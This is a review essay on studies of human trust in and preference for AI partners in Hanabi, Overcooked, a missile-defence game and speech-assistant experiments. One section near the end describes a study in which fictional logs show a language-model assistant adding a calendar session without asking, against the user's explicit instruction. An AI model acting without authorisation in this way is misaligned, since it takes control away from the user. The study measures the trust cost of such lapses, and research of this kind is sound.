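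The result for action entropy fits less well with the idea that people want predictable partners. Among the agents that weren't random, people gave higher ratings to those with more varied moves. Entropy is often treated as a measure of unpredictability, but action entropy measures only how often an agent makes each kind of move. A human partner also sees the situation in which the agent makes each move, so an agent with varied moves could still be predictable.

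Consider an invented agent with three rules. If hints have shown that one of its cards is playable, it plays the card. Otherwise it gives a hint if any tokens are left, and if there are none it discards. Suppose that over many games it plays on 40% of its turns, hints on 40% and discards on 20%. Its action entropy is

−(0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 1.52 bits.

An agent that chose among the three kinds of move at random would have almost the same entropy, 1.58 bits. Yet a person who knows the three rules can predict the first agent's kind of move every time, because both players can see everything the rules refer to. Given the situation, the first agent's entropy is zero, while the random agent's is still 1.58 bits.

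Suppose another agent chooses its actions at random, discarding 90% of the time, playing 5% and hinting 5%. Its action entropy is only 0.57 bits. Someone who ignored the table could guess 90% of its actions correctly, compared with 40% of the rule-follower's. Someone who knew both agents and watched the table would still guess only 90% of the random agent's actions, but all of the rule-follower's. So an agent whose actions vary more can be easier to predict.

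The study did not measure how much entropy remains in an agent's moves after people take the situation into account, which is the entropy that matters for their forecasts. Its closest measure was context independence. The researchers generated 500 logical descriptions of game situations from simple facts, such as whether a card had just been hinted, and measured how consistently each description predicted one kind of move and that move predicted the description. Agents with lower context independence, whose moves depended more on the wider situation, got better ratings (a correlation of −0.22, excluding the random agent).

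That fits the idea of a partner whose actions vary in ways that make sense in context, though a person would still have to understand the pattern to predict them. The researchers suggest that higher entropy may reflect a more sophisticated strategy, in which case people may have been rewarding skill.

### Moves that look like mistakes

According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account of the 2021 study, seemingly illogical moves caused much of the damage to trust. In the larger study, researchers tried to count such moves using the game-theory concept of a dominated move, which is one where some other available move is better whatever the other player does. They looked only at the immediate result, because they doubted that people judge a partner's move by working out many turns ahead.

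By this standard, an agent makes a dominated move when it discards a card it knows it could play, since playing it would score a point, or when it plays a card it knows will fail. Discarding a playable card can occasionally make sense over several turns, because it restores a hint token and the partner may hold another copy of the card, but to someone watching it still looks like throwing away a point.

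Among the non-random agents, the teamwork rating fell by about nine points, roughly a quarter of the scale, for each percentage-point increase in the share of turns with such discards. The paper says the discards cause the drop, but a correlation between agents can't establish that. None of these agents made such a discard on more than 0.5% of its turns, so a full percentage-point increase is well outside the observed range. Within that range, the fitted drop is at most four or five points.

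Most participants also probably never saw one of these discards. An agent takes around 30 turns in a full-length game, or 120 in four games. At a rate of 0.5%, it would make 0.6 such discards on average, and about 55% of participants would see none. The researchers measured this rate in games with other AIs, and it might be higher with people. But if it was similar, these discards can't directly explain most of the ratings. They may instead be a sign that an agent puzzled people in other ways.

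The opposite behaviour, playing a card that the agent knows is playable, had a smaller effect. Each extra percentage point in how often an agent did this was associated with a rating 0.64 points higher. The researchers think mistakes affect ratings more because people react more strongly to bad events than to good ones, which is plausible. They are more confident in the 0.64 figure than in the one for mistakes, because agents differed much more in how often they played cards they knew were playable.

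### Seven agents and many explanations

Without the random agent, all these correlations compare only seven agents. The 241 participants gave hundreds of ratings, which makes the p-values small, but all ratings of an agent share one value for action entropy or any other measure of its style. With so few agents, whatever the off-belief agents have in common will tend to correlate with high ratings, whether or not people care about it.

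The relationship between ratings and playing a card known to be unplayable depended on whether one agent, HolmesBot, was included. With only the random agent excluded, this mistake had no significant relationship with ratings (a correlation of 0.06). When the researchers also removed HolmesBot, whose games tended to end early, the correlation became −0.16, and each extra percentage point in the rate of this mistake was associated with a rating about 6.5 points lower.

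The measures also overlap. An agent that stood out on one often stood out on several, because the researchers took existing agents from earlier work instead of building agents that differed in one property at a time. Estimates became unstable when all the measures went into one statistical model, so the researchers tested each measure separately. They therefore could not tell whether variety still mattered among agents that scored equally well with people.

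The correlations also don't show that style matters more than results, even though the one for action entropy is higher (0.30 against 0.20 for team score). Each agent's entropy is averaged over many games between AIs, which evens out luck. The team score comes from a handful of games with one person, where a bad deck or one misread hint can lose many points. This noise weakens the score's correlation even if people care a great deal about the score. The teamwork rating also includes a predictability item, so anything that makes an agent seem predictable will raise the total a little.

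## Do Overcooked players prefer the partner with the higher score?

In Overcooked, the learned agent with the highest team score has usually received the best ratings too, whereas in Hanabi the team score was a poor predictor of which partner people would like. But the studies also differed in design. Unlike the first Hanabi experiment, most of the Overcooked studies compared agents with clearly different scores, and none included a rule-based partner.

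### Agents that would not give way

Carroll and colleagues built their version of Overcooked to show that skill in self-play doesn't carry over to human partners. In their user study, 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one of three agents. One agent had trained in ordinary self-play, another with a population of similar agents, and the third with a model that imitated human players. The third earned significantly more points than either of the others.

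The first two agents failed in ways their human partners could see. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot. If the person decided to fill the bottom one, the agent waited for them to deliver soup from the top. In Coordination Ring, these agents usually moved as if everyone would travel in one direction during any given part of the task. People didn't follow this pattern, so the two kept colliding until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model could lead or follow. When carrying a plate, it took the shortest route even if someone was in the way, but when carrying onions, it tended to adapt to the person's route.

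The self-play agents were rigid, so people could predict them fairly easily after some practice. In Cramped Room, the agents always took the same path to deliver a soup, even with a person in the way, and people learned to keep out of the way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why self-play agents did less badly with real people than with a simulated human, which couldn't learn. If so, predictability helped the team only because people adjusted to the agents.

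These are the researchers' impressions of how people and agents played, not measurements. The results they report are team scores. Each person played with only one agent, so nobody could compare partners.

### Training with a varied population

Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the human model had helped only because it exposed the agent to more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, but conceded that enough variety might recover most of the lost points. Two years later, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) showed that variety could do better than the human model.

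Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages. In the first, the researchers trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting points. Because these agents trained separately, they could settle on different habits, such as passing an oncoming cook on the left or on the right. The researchers saved a copy of each agent before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end of training, which gave them 96 partners of varied habits and skill.

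In the second stage, they trained a new agent to earn as many points as possible with partners drawn from this pool. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to their habits. It needed the clumsy partners as well as the finished ones. When the researchers trained an agent with only the finished versions, its average fell from 10.6 to 4.7 deliveries a round with a simulated human, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with untrained partners.

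After training, the agent's network no longer changes, but its memory of the round so far lets it respond to what its partner has been doing.

Strouse and colleagues tested this with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute rounds with various partners. After every second round, they said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with agents trained by self-play, by population play (in which 32 agents learn together) or with a model of human play. Participants also significantly preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others.

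The recordings suggest why. In four of the five kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spent more time moving than the other agents, which the researchers took as a sign that it got stuck less often. It also divided its cooking almost evenly between the two pots, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant wrote that "some of my partners seemed to know they needed to move around me", whereas others stayed stuck until the participant moved.

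One comparison in the study looks more like the 2021 Hanabi result. People preferred the agent trained with a human model to the population-play agent (p = 0.003), although they delivered about as many dishes with each. The preferred agent's habits may have been more familiar and so easier to anticipate, or it may have been in the way less often. Strouse and colleagues asked participants only to rate which partner they preferred, so the ratings can't separate these explanations. Both agents were learned, so the difference between written rules and training can't explain the preference.

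### One kitchen where the advantage disappeared

McDonald and Gonzalez produced variety with a single network instead of a population. During training, each agent earned the usual team points plus a personal bonus:

reward = team points + ω₁ × dishes delivered + ω₂ × onions put in a pot + ω₃ × soups put in a dish.

The last three terms count only the agent's own actions. At the start of each training round, the algorithm drew new weights ω from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and showed each agent its own weights. A large positive ω₂ encouraged an agent to fill pots, while a negative ω₂ encouraged it to leave that job to its partner. Because the network played with copies of itself under different weights, it trained with partners that behaved in many different ways.

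In their first experiment, the researchers set all three weights to zero and hid them from participants. The resulting agent had been trained for variety but pursued only the team's points. Each of the 59 participants compared it with an ordinary self-play agent ten times, twice in each kitchen. For each comparison, they played a round with each agent in the same kitchen, in random order, and then said which they preferred.

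In four kitchens, people scored significantly higher with the new agent, and most of them preferred it. The exception was Forced Coordination, where the new agent had no advantage in either score or preference, so preference followed score there too.

The likely reason is the way Forced Coordination divides the work. One cook hands over onions and dishes, and the other does everything that the three bonuses reward. The bonuses therefore did not vary how the supplier behaved. A person was always the supplier in the experiment, and the AI had trained with suppliers that were too much alike.

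The Forced Coordination result makes the link between score and preference more convincing. If people had liked the new agent for something unrelated to the score, such as smoother movement, they might still have shown some preference for it in the one kitchen where it brought no extra points. But there are only five kitchens, and McDonald and Gonzalez compared averages. They did not report whether each person tended to choose the partner they had just scored more with, which would be a stricter test.

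### Three studies from 2026

By 2026 Fictitious Co-Play had become a standard baseline. In three new studies, researchers tested other ways to train agents to play with unfamiliar partners, and asked people about more than which partner they preferred. We can use their results to check whether the highest-scoring partner was also the best liked, and whether people found it consistent.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained a small population of agents in randomly generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each, as in Fictitious Co-Play. They then trained a final agent with this population, again in generated kitchens. The final agent also had to predict the kitchen's next state, which it couldn't do well without predicting its partner's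 move.

In the human test, 73 people each played in one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, for one round with each of six agents. The new agent had the highest average score, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other five agents had. After each round, people rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with several statements, including that the agent adapted to them, that it acted consistently and that it was frustrating. They rated the new agent as more adaptive than the others, less frustrating and less often in their way.

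Among the ratings Zhang and colleagues discuss, the highest-scoring agent also did best on those closest to liking. They did not ask people to pick a favourite, and they draw no conclusion from the ratings of consistency or enjoyment. Their results support a link between score and responsiveness, but don't show that people also wanted a consistent partner.

Some of the agent's behaviour would be hard for a person to predict. In one example from Coordination Ring, the top pot holds two onions, the right pot holds one, and the agent is carrying another. With a well-trained AI partner, the agent tends to drop its onion in the right pot, which is closer, because the partner will probably fill the other. With a less skilled partner, it tends to complete the top pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. To predict which pot it would choose, a person would need to know how skilled the agent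 judged its partner to be, as well as the state of the kitchen. The researchers demonstrated this with AI partners, so people may not have encountered it.

The researchers did measure how well the agent predicted human players' movements. Its forecasts were better than chance, and they were more accurate in rounds where the team scored well. This could mean that good forecasts help the agent cooperate, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled players are simply easier to predict.

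Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, created varied partners by blocking certain situations in the game. During training, an algorithm picks a situation, such as a cook standing in a particular spot, and subtracts points from the partner's reward as it gets close, so the partner learns another way to make soup. The agent that people later play with trains with these partners and with copies of itself, but it isn't penalized or told what its partner is avoiding. The algorithm gradually stops blocking situations that a cook can't do without, such as picking up a plate, because blocking them would produce useless partners.

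In games between AIs, state blocking greatly reduced the harm from private habits. In Coordination Ring, ordinary self-play agents averaged 287 points with copies of themselves but 41 with separately trained agents. Agents trained with state blocking averaged 333 and 316 in the same pairings.

Forty people then played one-minute rounds with seven learned agents in all five kitchens, 35 rounds each, without knowing which agent was which. The state-blocking agent had the highest average score in every kitchen. It also collided with people least often per delivery and received the highest rating for "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team". Kang and colleagues didn't ask participants to rate anything else, including consistency, and good coordination isn't quite the same as being liked.

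The third study gives weaker support. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, trained an agent to lead a team towards better ways of working. They first trained a pool of teams, rewarding agents for actions that made a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. A second network learned to recognise which of these teams the current play most resembled. The final agent earned a bonus whenever play became more like that of the higher-scoring teams.

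Thirty people took part, ten of them alone with an AI and twenty in pairs that shared one AI teammate. Everyone played with three learned agents in three kitchens. Teams scored significantly higher with the steering agent than with either of the other two in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. People playing alone with it in the Pipeline kitchen, where soup requires a long chain of steps, averaged 251 points, compared with 217 and 174 with the other agents. Pairs in the Forced Coordination kitchen averaged 479 points with it, compared with 435 and 423. With only ten teams of each size, the study could easily have missed smaller differences.

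After three games with an agent, participants answered questions about fluency, trust, satisfaction and the balance of work. Sheng and Paleja write that participants "generally" rated the steering agent more favourably than the other two, but report no significance test. One question asked whether the AI's actions were "reliable and predictable", which left no good answer for someone who found an agent predictably unhelpful. The researchers report the answers to this question only as part of broader averages. In the pairs, people trusted their human teammate more than any of the AIs.

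This study also differed from the others in pace. The game advanced only after every player had chosen an action, and a single game took three to six minutes. People had time to think about what the AI was doing, so the results are weaker evidence about real-time play.

### Did anyone prefer a lower-scoring partner?

None of these studies found that people, on average, preferred an agent with which they scored significantly lower. Every agent was trained rather than scripted, so the studies also can't show whether Overcooked players would prefer a scripted agent, as players in the first Hanabi study preferred SmartBot. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study cooperation with new partners, so the others may include a counterexample.

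The closest evidence comes from McDonald and Gonzalez's second experiment, in which people who could set their partner's behaviour often didn't choose settings that would have scored as well or better. However, they were deciding how one agent should behave, rather than choosing between two agents after playing with both.

The agent that earns the most points could still annoy its partner. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that stocks both onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so efficient self-play agents make only onion soup, and a Fictitious Co-Play agent trained with them never has a partner that makes tomato soup. When a person starts one, the agent spoils it. Someone who prefers tomato soup might accept a lower score in exchange for a partner that helps make it.

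Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce poor partners if the points don't match how people approach the task. This problem is hard to see in the usual experiments because they offer one kind of soup and award the same points for every delivery. That leaves participants little to want from a partner except more soup and fewer collisions, and a better agent provides both.

### Why Hanabi may be different

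One explanation is that good teamwork is easier to see in Overcooked. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so if an agent steps aside or fetches the dish its partner needs, the benefit is obvious within seconds. The qualities that raise the score also make an agent more pleasant to play with, since a partner that blocks the corridor wastes time and irritates people. Kang and colleagues' figures fit this account, as the same agent had the most points, the fewest collisions and the best ratings.

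In Hanabi, a helpful action, such as a discard, can look like a mistake. A player may not learn until much later whether a partner's strange hint was clever or careless. If the game goes badly, it's hard to say whose fault it was.

Mistakes are also easier to repair in Overcooked than in Hanabi. Strouse and colleagues' version of Overcooked ran at five steps a second, so a single blocked step lost a fifth of a second. A standoff lasts longer, but either cook can end it by moving. An agent that steps back repairs most of the damage, even if the person failed to predict its first move. In Hanabi, a life or card lost to a misread hint can't be recovered, so it is more important to understand a partner beforehand.

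An Overcooked agent can also raise the score without its partner understanding it at all. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) analysed data from 23 people who each played 20 rounds in Cramped Room with the same self-play agent. Their scores stayed about level, while pairs of human players steadily improved. The researchers' explanation is that the agent could do most of the work alone, so the person's learning hardly affected the score. Over time people made more of the deliveries, with no visible effect on the score. They may have enjoyed delivering soup, or wanted to feel useful. In Hanabi no player can do most of the work alone, because players can't see their own cards.

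The contrast between the games may still be smaller than it looks. Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in score between their two Hanabi agents, so score is unlikely to explain which one people preferred. In most of the Overcooked comparisons, one agent scored clearly higher. When Strouse and colleagues compared two agents with similar scores, people still preferred one of them. Perhaps people in both games favour the higher-scoring partner when the gap is large enough to notice, and judge by other qualities when it isn't.

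The players also differed in experience. Much of the hostility to the learned Hanabi agent came from experts, while many of the Overcooked participants were recruited online and had only a short tutorial. They had fewer conventions for an agent to violate, and an experienced Overcooked team might be less forgiving of an agent that ignored its routines.

The researchers' aims could also have made the results look more uniform. In each Overcooked comparison, researchers tested a training method that they had developed and hoped to promote, and a method that raised scores but irritated people would have made a less attractive paper. Siu and colleagues, by contrast, tested two agents that other people had built.

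A better comparison would use agents with equal scores in both games, or change how much Overcooked players can see. Zhang and colleagues mention newer versions of the game in which the cooks see only part of the kitchen. If good moves look bad because information is hidden, people playing those versions should care less about the score and more about whether they can understand their partner.

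## Does predictability raise trust when the AI's skill is held equal?

The Hanabi and Overcooked studies compared agents that differed in many ways besides predictability. The experiment that comes closest to varying only predictability used neither game.

### Constant and random aiming errors

In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021), 30 people, mostly postgraduate students, played a game in which they defended cities from falling missiles. An agent aimed the gun, but only the person could fire it, and they could take over the aiming at any time. Participants first played alone and then with five agents in varying order, for three 90-second rounds each. After every round with an agent, they rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11.

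One agent aimed perfectly and the other four made errors. Two of these had a constant offset, such as always aiming above and to the right of the missile, plus some random scatter. The other two were less predictable because they had only random scatter, so nobody could tell which way the next shot would miss. Each pair contained an accurate agent, which hit about 70% of the missiles when playing alone in simulations, and an inaccurate one, which hit about 30%. All five followed a fixed aiming formula written by the researchers, and none adapted to its partner.

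| Agent | Trust (1–11) | Share of missiles hit | Seconds per round the person aimed | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, constant offset | 7.82 | 0.82 | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| Accurate, random error | 6.28 | 0.72 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| Inaccurate, constant offset | 2.16 | 0.60 | 24.2 | 14.6 |
| Inaccurate, random error | 2.17 | 0.58 | 27.7 | 15.5 |
| Perfect | 10.61 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| None | – | 0.64 | 25.1 | – |

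With the accurate agents, predictability made a large difference. People trusted the agent with the constant offset more, hit more missiles with it, took over less often and found the game less demanding. With the inaccurate agents, trust was equally low whether or not people could foresee the errors. Teams with these agents hit slightly fewer missiles than people had hit alone, despite people's extra practice by then.

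One passage in the paper identifies Beta and Delta as the accurate agents, but the tables and results identify Alpha and Gamma. The tables are almost certainly right, because people hit far more missiles with Alpha and Gamma. *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust in Real Time* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report of the same experiment, also lists those two as having little random scatter, although its text contains the same error.

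A constant error is less harmful because a person can learn to correct it. Suppose that one agent aims 40 pixels too high on average, with a random scatter of 30 pixels around that point. Its typical miss, measured as the root mean square, is

√(40² + 30²) = 50 pixels.

Another agent has no offset but a random scatter of 50 pixels, so the two are about equally accurate on their own. Someone who learns to allow for the first agent's offset cuts its typical miss to 30 pixels. They can't correct for the second agent's misses, because they don't know which way it will miss.

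Teams with the accurate constant-offset agent hit 82% of the missiles, compared with roughly 70% for the agent alone. Teams with the accurate random-error agent hit 72%, so the human partner added very little. People aimed for only about five seconds a round with the constant-offset agent, so their corrections must have been quick. Some may have timed their shots to suit the offset, but the researchers didn't measure how people compensated.

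Daronnat and colleagues held the agent's own skill roughly equal, but not the team score. People may have trusted the constant-offset agent more because they could predict where it would aim, or because their team scored higher with it. The results for the inaccurate agents slightly favour the second explanation, since their team scores and trust ratings were both nearly the same. But those ratings were close to the bottom of the scale, which left little room for a difference.

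Trust correlated more strongly with the time people spent aiming themselves (−0.80) than with the share of missiles they hit (0.61). Having to step in may damage trust more than a poor result does, but people also step in because they distrust an agent. Much of the correlation probably comes from the wide gap between good and bad agents.

The agents may also not have been equally skilled. The researchers tested for a significant difference in the simulations and found none, which doesn't prove that the agents were equal. The paper is unclear about whether the offset affected accuracy. According to the text, only the random scatter did, but according to a caption, a larger offset lowered accuracy too.

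### People also make themselves predictable

When people coordinate, they make their actions more regular. In *Making oneself predictable* (2011), the psychologist Cordula Vesper and colleagues asked pairs to press keys at the same moment or in close succession. People's timing varied less than when they did the same task alone, and pairs with steadier timing coordinated better. This link disappeared when two people worked side by side without trying to coordinate.

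A follow-up, *Joint Action Coordination through Strategic Reduction of Variability* (Vesper, Schmitz and colleagues, 2013), tested when people rely on this strategy. Twelve pairs steered cursors across a screen and tried to reach a target together. In one condition, a board hid the partner's screen and movements. People then moved faster and more regularly than when they could see each other, and they coordinated equally well. Regular timing predicted better coordination only when the partner was hidden, probably because people who could see each other adjusted to each other's movements as they went.

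This may be another reason people can manage with a less predictable partner in Overcooked, where they can see what it is doing, than in Hanabi.

The steadier timing might also arise without any strategy, because people speed up in company or unconsciously imitate each other. Glover and Dixon tested this in *The Role of Predictability in Cooperative and Competitive Joint Action* by keeping the task the same and changing only the goal. After a tone, one person pressed a key, and a second person then had to press another key as soon as possible. The first person tried to help the second in some rounds and to hinder them in others.

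The first person's timing had a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds when helping and 2.6 seconds when hindering. The second person took 199 milliseconds to respond to a helper and 232 to a hinderer. How well they could anticipate each press explained this delay, and whether the pair was cooperating or competing explained nothing further. Glover and Dixon then replaced the first person with a schematic hand, and unpredictable timing slowed people down in much the same way. A predictable partner can therefore improve someone's performance even when the partner isn't a person.

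None of these experiments measured trust or liking, and timing is only one part of what people need to predict. In *Making oneself predictable in linguistic interactions*, people who produced definitions together started their turns after more consistent delays than people working alone. But outsiders found it harder to guess the last word of the joint definitions, possibly because the tasks differed in difficulty.

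### Showing people an AI cook's settings

McDonald and Gonzalez changed what people knew about a learned agent. It was the Overcooked agent that had trained with changing bonuses for particular jobs, a method they call behaviour shaping. Its network receives the weights of those bonuses as an input. An ordinary policy gives the probability π(a | o) of an action a when the agent observes o. A behaviour-shaping policy gives

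π(a | o, ω),

where ω is the list of weights. During training, the same kitchen calls for different behaviour under different weights, so the network learns to act differently depending on ω. Afterwards, anyone can change the agent's behaviour by entering new weights, without training it again.

The researchers hid these weights from participants in their first experiment. In the second, 116 people played with agents that had two settings, one for putting onions in pots and one for both putting soup in dishes and delivering it. Each could be "Encourage" (a weight of 1), "Neutral" (0) or "Discourage" (−1).

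Everyone played in two kitchens, with three kinds of partner in each: one with random, hidden settings, one with random settings shown on screen, and one whose settings people chose themselves. They played three rounds with each and earned a bonus for every dish delivered. After each round, they rated how predictable, effective and enjoyable their partner had been on a 21-step scale. The table shows how much each feature changed these ratings, after adjusting for the kitchen, the settings and the team score.

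| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings shown instead of hidden | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings chosen by the player instead of hidden | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Each extra dish delivered | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

The comparison between shown and hidden settings best isolates predictability, because the researchers used the same network and drew the settings at random in both cases. Seeing the settings made the partner seem more predictable, but not significantly more effective or enjoyable. A small benefit is still possible, since the 95% confidence interval for enjoyment reaches about +0.63, roughly what half an extra dish would add.

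Because the analysis adjusts for team score, it leaves out any enjoyment people gained from scoring more when they could see the settings. It therefore tests whether people enjoy a predictable partner more, apart from any effect on score, and it finds little sign that they do. This may be partly because the settings were random. Someone who learns that their partner will avoid the onions can predict it better, but they may have wanted it to handle the onions.

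Choosing the settings improved all three ratings. The gains in effectiveness and enjoyment were each about as large as those from one extra dish. The researchers also compared chosen settings directly with shown ones, adjusting for how closely people thought the partner had followed the settings. In that comparison, the controllable partner seemed no more predictable, but people still rated it 0.94 points more effective and 0.83 points more enjoyable, so control must have offered something besides predictability.

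People may have liked being in charge, or they may just have liked a partner that did the jobs they wanted it to do. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking people which settings they wanted, giving them those settings, and telling some of them that the computer had picked at random.

For the tenth and final round in each kitchen, people chose which kind of partner to play with, and most chose the controllable one. This choice is stronger evidence than a questionnaire because it affected their bonus. People also rated partners higher when the partners seemed to follow the settings. For ratings of effectiveness and enjoyment, this mattered more when people had chosen the settings themselves.

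The predictability ratings call for some caution because they rose by 0.90 points with every extra dish. People may score more with partners they can predict, or they may rate successful partners higher on everything. Neither McDonald and Gonzalez nor Daronnat and colleagues asked participants to forecast the agent's next move, which would have measured predictability directly.

### Do people choose settings that make a partner predictable?

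McDonald and Gonzalez also looked at the settings people chose for the final round. They expected people who valued predictability to encourage one job and discourage the other. An agent with those settings concentrates on a single job, so its behaviour should have lower entropy.

In Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Cramped Room, people favoured one-sided settings, although other settings scored as well or better on average. In Counter Circuit, they were split between a one-sided setting and one that encouraged both jobs, neither of which was the best choice. In Forced Coordination, the great majority chose to encourage both jobs, which makes sense because the AI has to do both there. The researchers see "some indication" here that people value predictability over performance.

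This is weak evidence that people were giving up points for predictability. They had played only three rounds with the controllable partner in each kitchen, so they could have tried at most three of the nine combinations. They also couldn't see the averages from many people's games that showed which settings scored better, and picking a worse setting unknowingly doesn't show that someone cares less about the score. Where another setting scored only equally well, people gave up no points by making a one-sided choice.

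People have other reasons to want a partner that sticks to one job. If the AI fills the pots and the person delivers the soup, they will probably get in each other's way less often. The person also has less to keep track of and gets a useful job of their own.

As in Hanabi, low entropy isn't the same as predictability. A cook that does every job itself whenever it can might be as easy to predict as one that only handles onions. The researchers collected predictability ratings after every round but don't report whether partners with one-sided settings seemed more predictable.

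### An assistant that is right but ignores instructions

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model assistants that start useful work before the user asks. It controlled the outcome completely by writing it into fictional logs. Thirty students and professionals read four of these logs, each covering a week, and imagined themselves as the user.

In one log, a user taking a language class tells the assistant to ask before adding any review session to the calendar. The assistant asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session without asking and tells the user afterward. The session covers the right material and doesn't clash with anything. Participants rated their trust in the assistant from 1 to 5 at days 2, 4 and 7.

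Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an assistant stopped respecting the user's wishes, but rose by only 1.27 when it began respecting them again. If it lapsed once and then behaved well again, average trust dropped from 4.43 at the start to 3.43 at the end, even though the lapse did the user no harm and participants found the assistant's last action entirely appropriate. The lapse had made the assistant harder to rely on, and one participant explained that "there is no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior".

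Other logs complicate this apparent evidence for predictability. In them, the assistant disregarded the user's wishes every time, for instance by repeatedly asking for approval after the user had told it to go ahead. Readers could soon predict what it would do, but each further lapse still lowered trust by another 0.44 points on average. Consistency was not enough to stop the decline, because people wanted the assistant to do as it was told.

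Participants also compared pairs of assistants in which one followed the user's wishes about approval but made a small omission, and the other did complete work but ignored those wishes. When the user had asked to approve everything first, participants chose the assistant with the omission 68.3% of the time. When the user had told the assistant to go ahead without asking, they chose the one with the omission only 15.0% of the time. To get complete work, they were more willing to accept an unnecessary question than an unauthorised action. Their preference for the assistant that asked first doesn't show that they would accept a worse final result, because asking gives the user a chance to fix the omission.

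The participants read about an assistant rather than depending on one, and they had nothing at stake. The questionnaire also told them to consider how well they could predict the assistant when they rated their trust, so trust and predictability weren't measured fully separately. Still, language models would have been a poor substitute for the participants. When Oh and colleagues had two models rate trust in simulated interactions, the ratings correlated strongly with the quality of the work (0.70) and only weakly with whether the assistant had respected the user's wishes about approval (0.23).

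### From cause to motive

Daronnat and colleagues chose which way each agent would miss, so the extra trust in the accurate constant-offset agent very probably came from its pattern of errors, or from an effect of that pattern, such as a higher team score. Comparisons of whole agents, such as SmartBot and Other-Play, can't support that conclusion. But the finding that predictability raised trust doesn't explain why people valued it.

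The Overcooked results suggest that much of predictability's value comes from how people can use it to play better. When McDonald and Gonzalez adjusted for the team score, people hardly enjoyed playing with a partner more when it seemed more predictable. They didn't ask about trust, though, and people can trust a partner more without enjoying the game more.

Some evidence that people value predictability comes from other settings. *Understanding Unpredictability* (Gerten, 2020) reports seven experiments on social interactions in which people gave up a substantial part of their possible returns to ensure they had a predictable partner. They may have disliked unpredictable partners, or simply preferred steady returns to risky ones.

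A small change to the missile game would help separate these motives. The researchers could increase the constant-offset agent's random scatter until teams hit the same share of missiles with it as with the random-error agent. In the invented example, its scatter would rise from 30 to 50 pixels and its typical miss from 50 to 64. The constant-offset agent would then be less accurate on its own, but equally useful to someone who had learned to allow for the offset. If people still trusted it more, a higher team score could not be the reason.

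## When do people like a partner that adapts to them?

In the missile game, a constant error did less harm because people could learn it and allow for it. An adaptive agent may prevent this by changing its behaviour, as Klein and colleagues warned in 2004. But it may also save people from having to adjust. Experimental results are mixed, partly because researchers have called very different kinds of behaviour "adaptive".

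### An assistant that varied how it spoke

*Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents* (Edwards, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest result against adaptation. Eighty people watched short videos of someone else playing Tetris while a voice assistant interrupted the player with an unrelated question, such as which film they had last watched. Each person saw 12 videos with a static assistant and 12 with an adaptive one.

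The static assistant spoke about four seconds after its cue, always at the same speed, and read the question exactly as it appeared on the screen. The adaptive assistant copied how people in earlier experiments had interrupted Tetris players. It waited for a quiet moment in the game and reworded every question. It spoke sooner and 10% faster if a caption marked the game as urgent, and began with a phrase such as "excuse me" if the game was easy.

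People thought the adaptive assistant asked its questions less appropriately than the static one (2.21 out of 5, against 2.75), though the researchers had expected it to do better on every measure. They also rated it lower on competence and dependability, with an average total of 37.3 on nine seven-point scales, against 42.8. They didn't find it any more human-like or rate its timing any better, even though the researchers had made the static assistant avoid asking during quiet moments.

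Edwards and colleagues think the adaptive assistant came across as inconsistent. One of the nine scales runs from "inconsistent" to "consistent", but they don't report it separately, so the results show only that people rated the assistant less competent and dependable overall.

The rewording may have caused much of the negative effect. The assistant was sometimes terse ("Got any pets?" for "Do you have any cats or dogs?") and sometimes chatty, and the researchers balanced the two styles across easy, hard, urgent and non-urgent games. Style was therefore unrelated to what was happening in the game, so nobody could have learned to predict it. Viewers could also see the original question on the screen, so they may have thought the rewording was a mistake.

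The assistant was also adapting to someone other than the participants, so they had nothing to gain from a well-timed interruption, and many of them played too little Tetris to recognise one. The static assistant behaved much like the assistants they already knew, and they gave it almost the same dependability score as those (42.2).

### An adviser that takes on the person's priorities

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, had a software agent adapt to what its partner wanted. Twelve engineering students searched a simulated town for threats, 40 sites at a time. At each site, the agent recommended whether to use an armoured robot for protection. Using the robot took time, and going without it risked injury to a soldier. The right choice depended on how a person weighed the two:

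reward = −w × health lost − (1 − w) × time lost.

A person with a high w cares mostly about the soldier's health. The agent can estimate w from the person's choices, but it must allow for the chance that they are just following its advice. Its model assumes that people accept a recommendation outright with a probability equal to their trust, t, and otherwise decide for themselves. If q is the chance that they would choose the recommended action on their own, they follow the advice with probability t + (1 − t)q.

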